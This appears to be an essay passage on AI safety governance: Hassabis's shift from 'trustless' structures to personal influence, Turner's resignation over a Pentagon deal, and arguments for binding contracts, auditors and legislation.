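Hassabis has changed his view of safety since he sold DeepMind. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he now says. According to Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good character. He later focused on building trust, so that he would have a say when a safety question came up.

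OpenAI's 2023 crisis gives this view some support, because the board had every legal power it needed and still lost to a chief executive whom the staff wanted back. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon also supports it, because the stand came from the company's leaders. But Turner asks what Hassabis's seat has achieved, given that the Pentagon deal contains no binding limit. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot know. Another problem, as Hassabis's change of job in August suggests, is that a person's influence lasts only while they hold a suitable position, and other people at Google decide whether Hassabis holds one.

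Turner concluded that society cannot rely on ethical people to hold to their principles. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. Axios similarly argued that company contracts on military AI will remain open to loopholes unless Congress acts. The best evidence for this view is that the attorneys general made OpenAI change a plan it had said was necessary.

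The Pentagon dispute complicates the case for law, because the government was the customer and wanted fewer limits than the laboratory did. "Lawful use" also restricts very little where the law is weak. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can already buy people's data from brokers and have AI analyse it, although several laws seem to prohibit mass surveillance. A law would have to bind the government as well as the laboratories, and members of that government would write it.

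Hassabis and Turner may disagree less than they seem to. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes his call for a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. He seems to have given up on structures inside companies more than on rules in general. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, also did not put much weight on his own new role. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.
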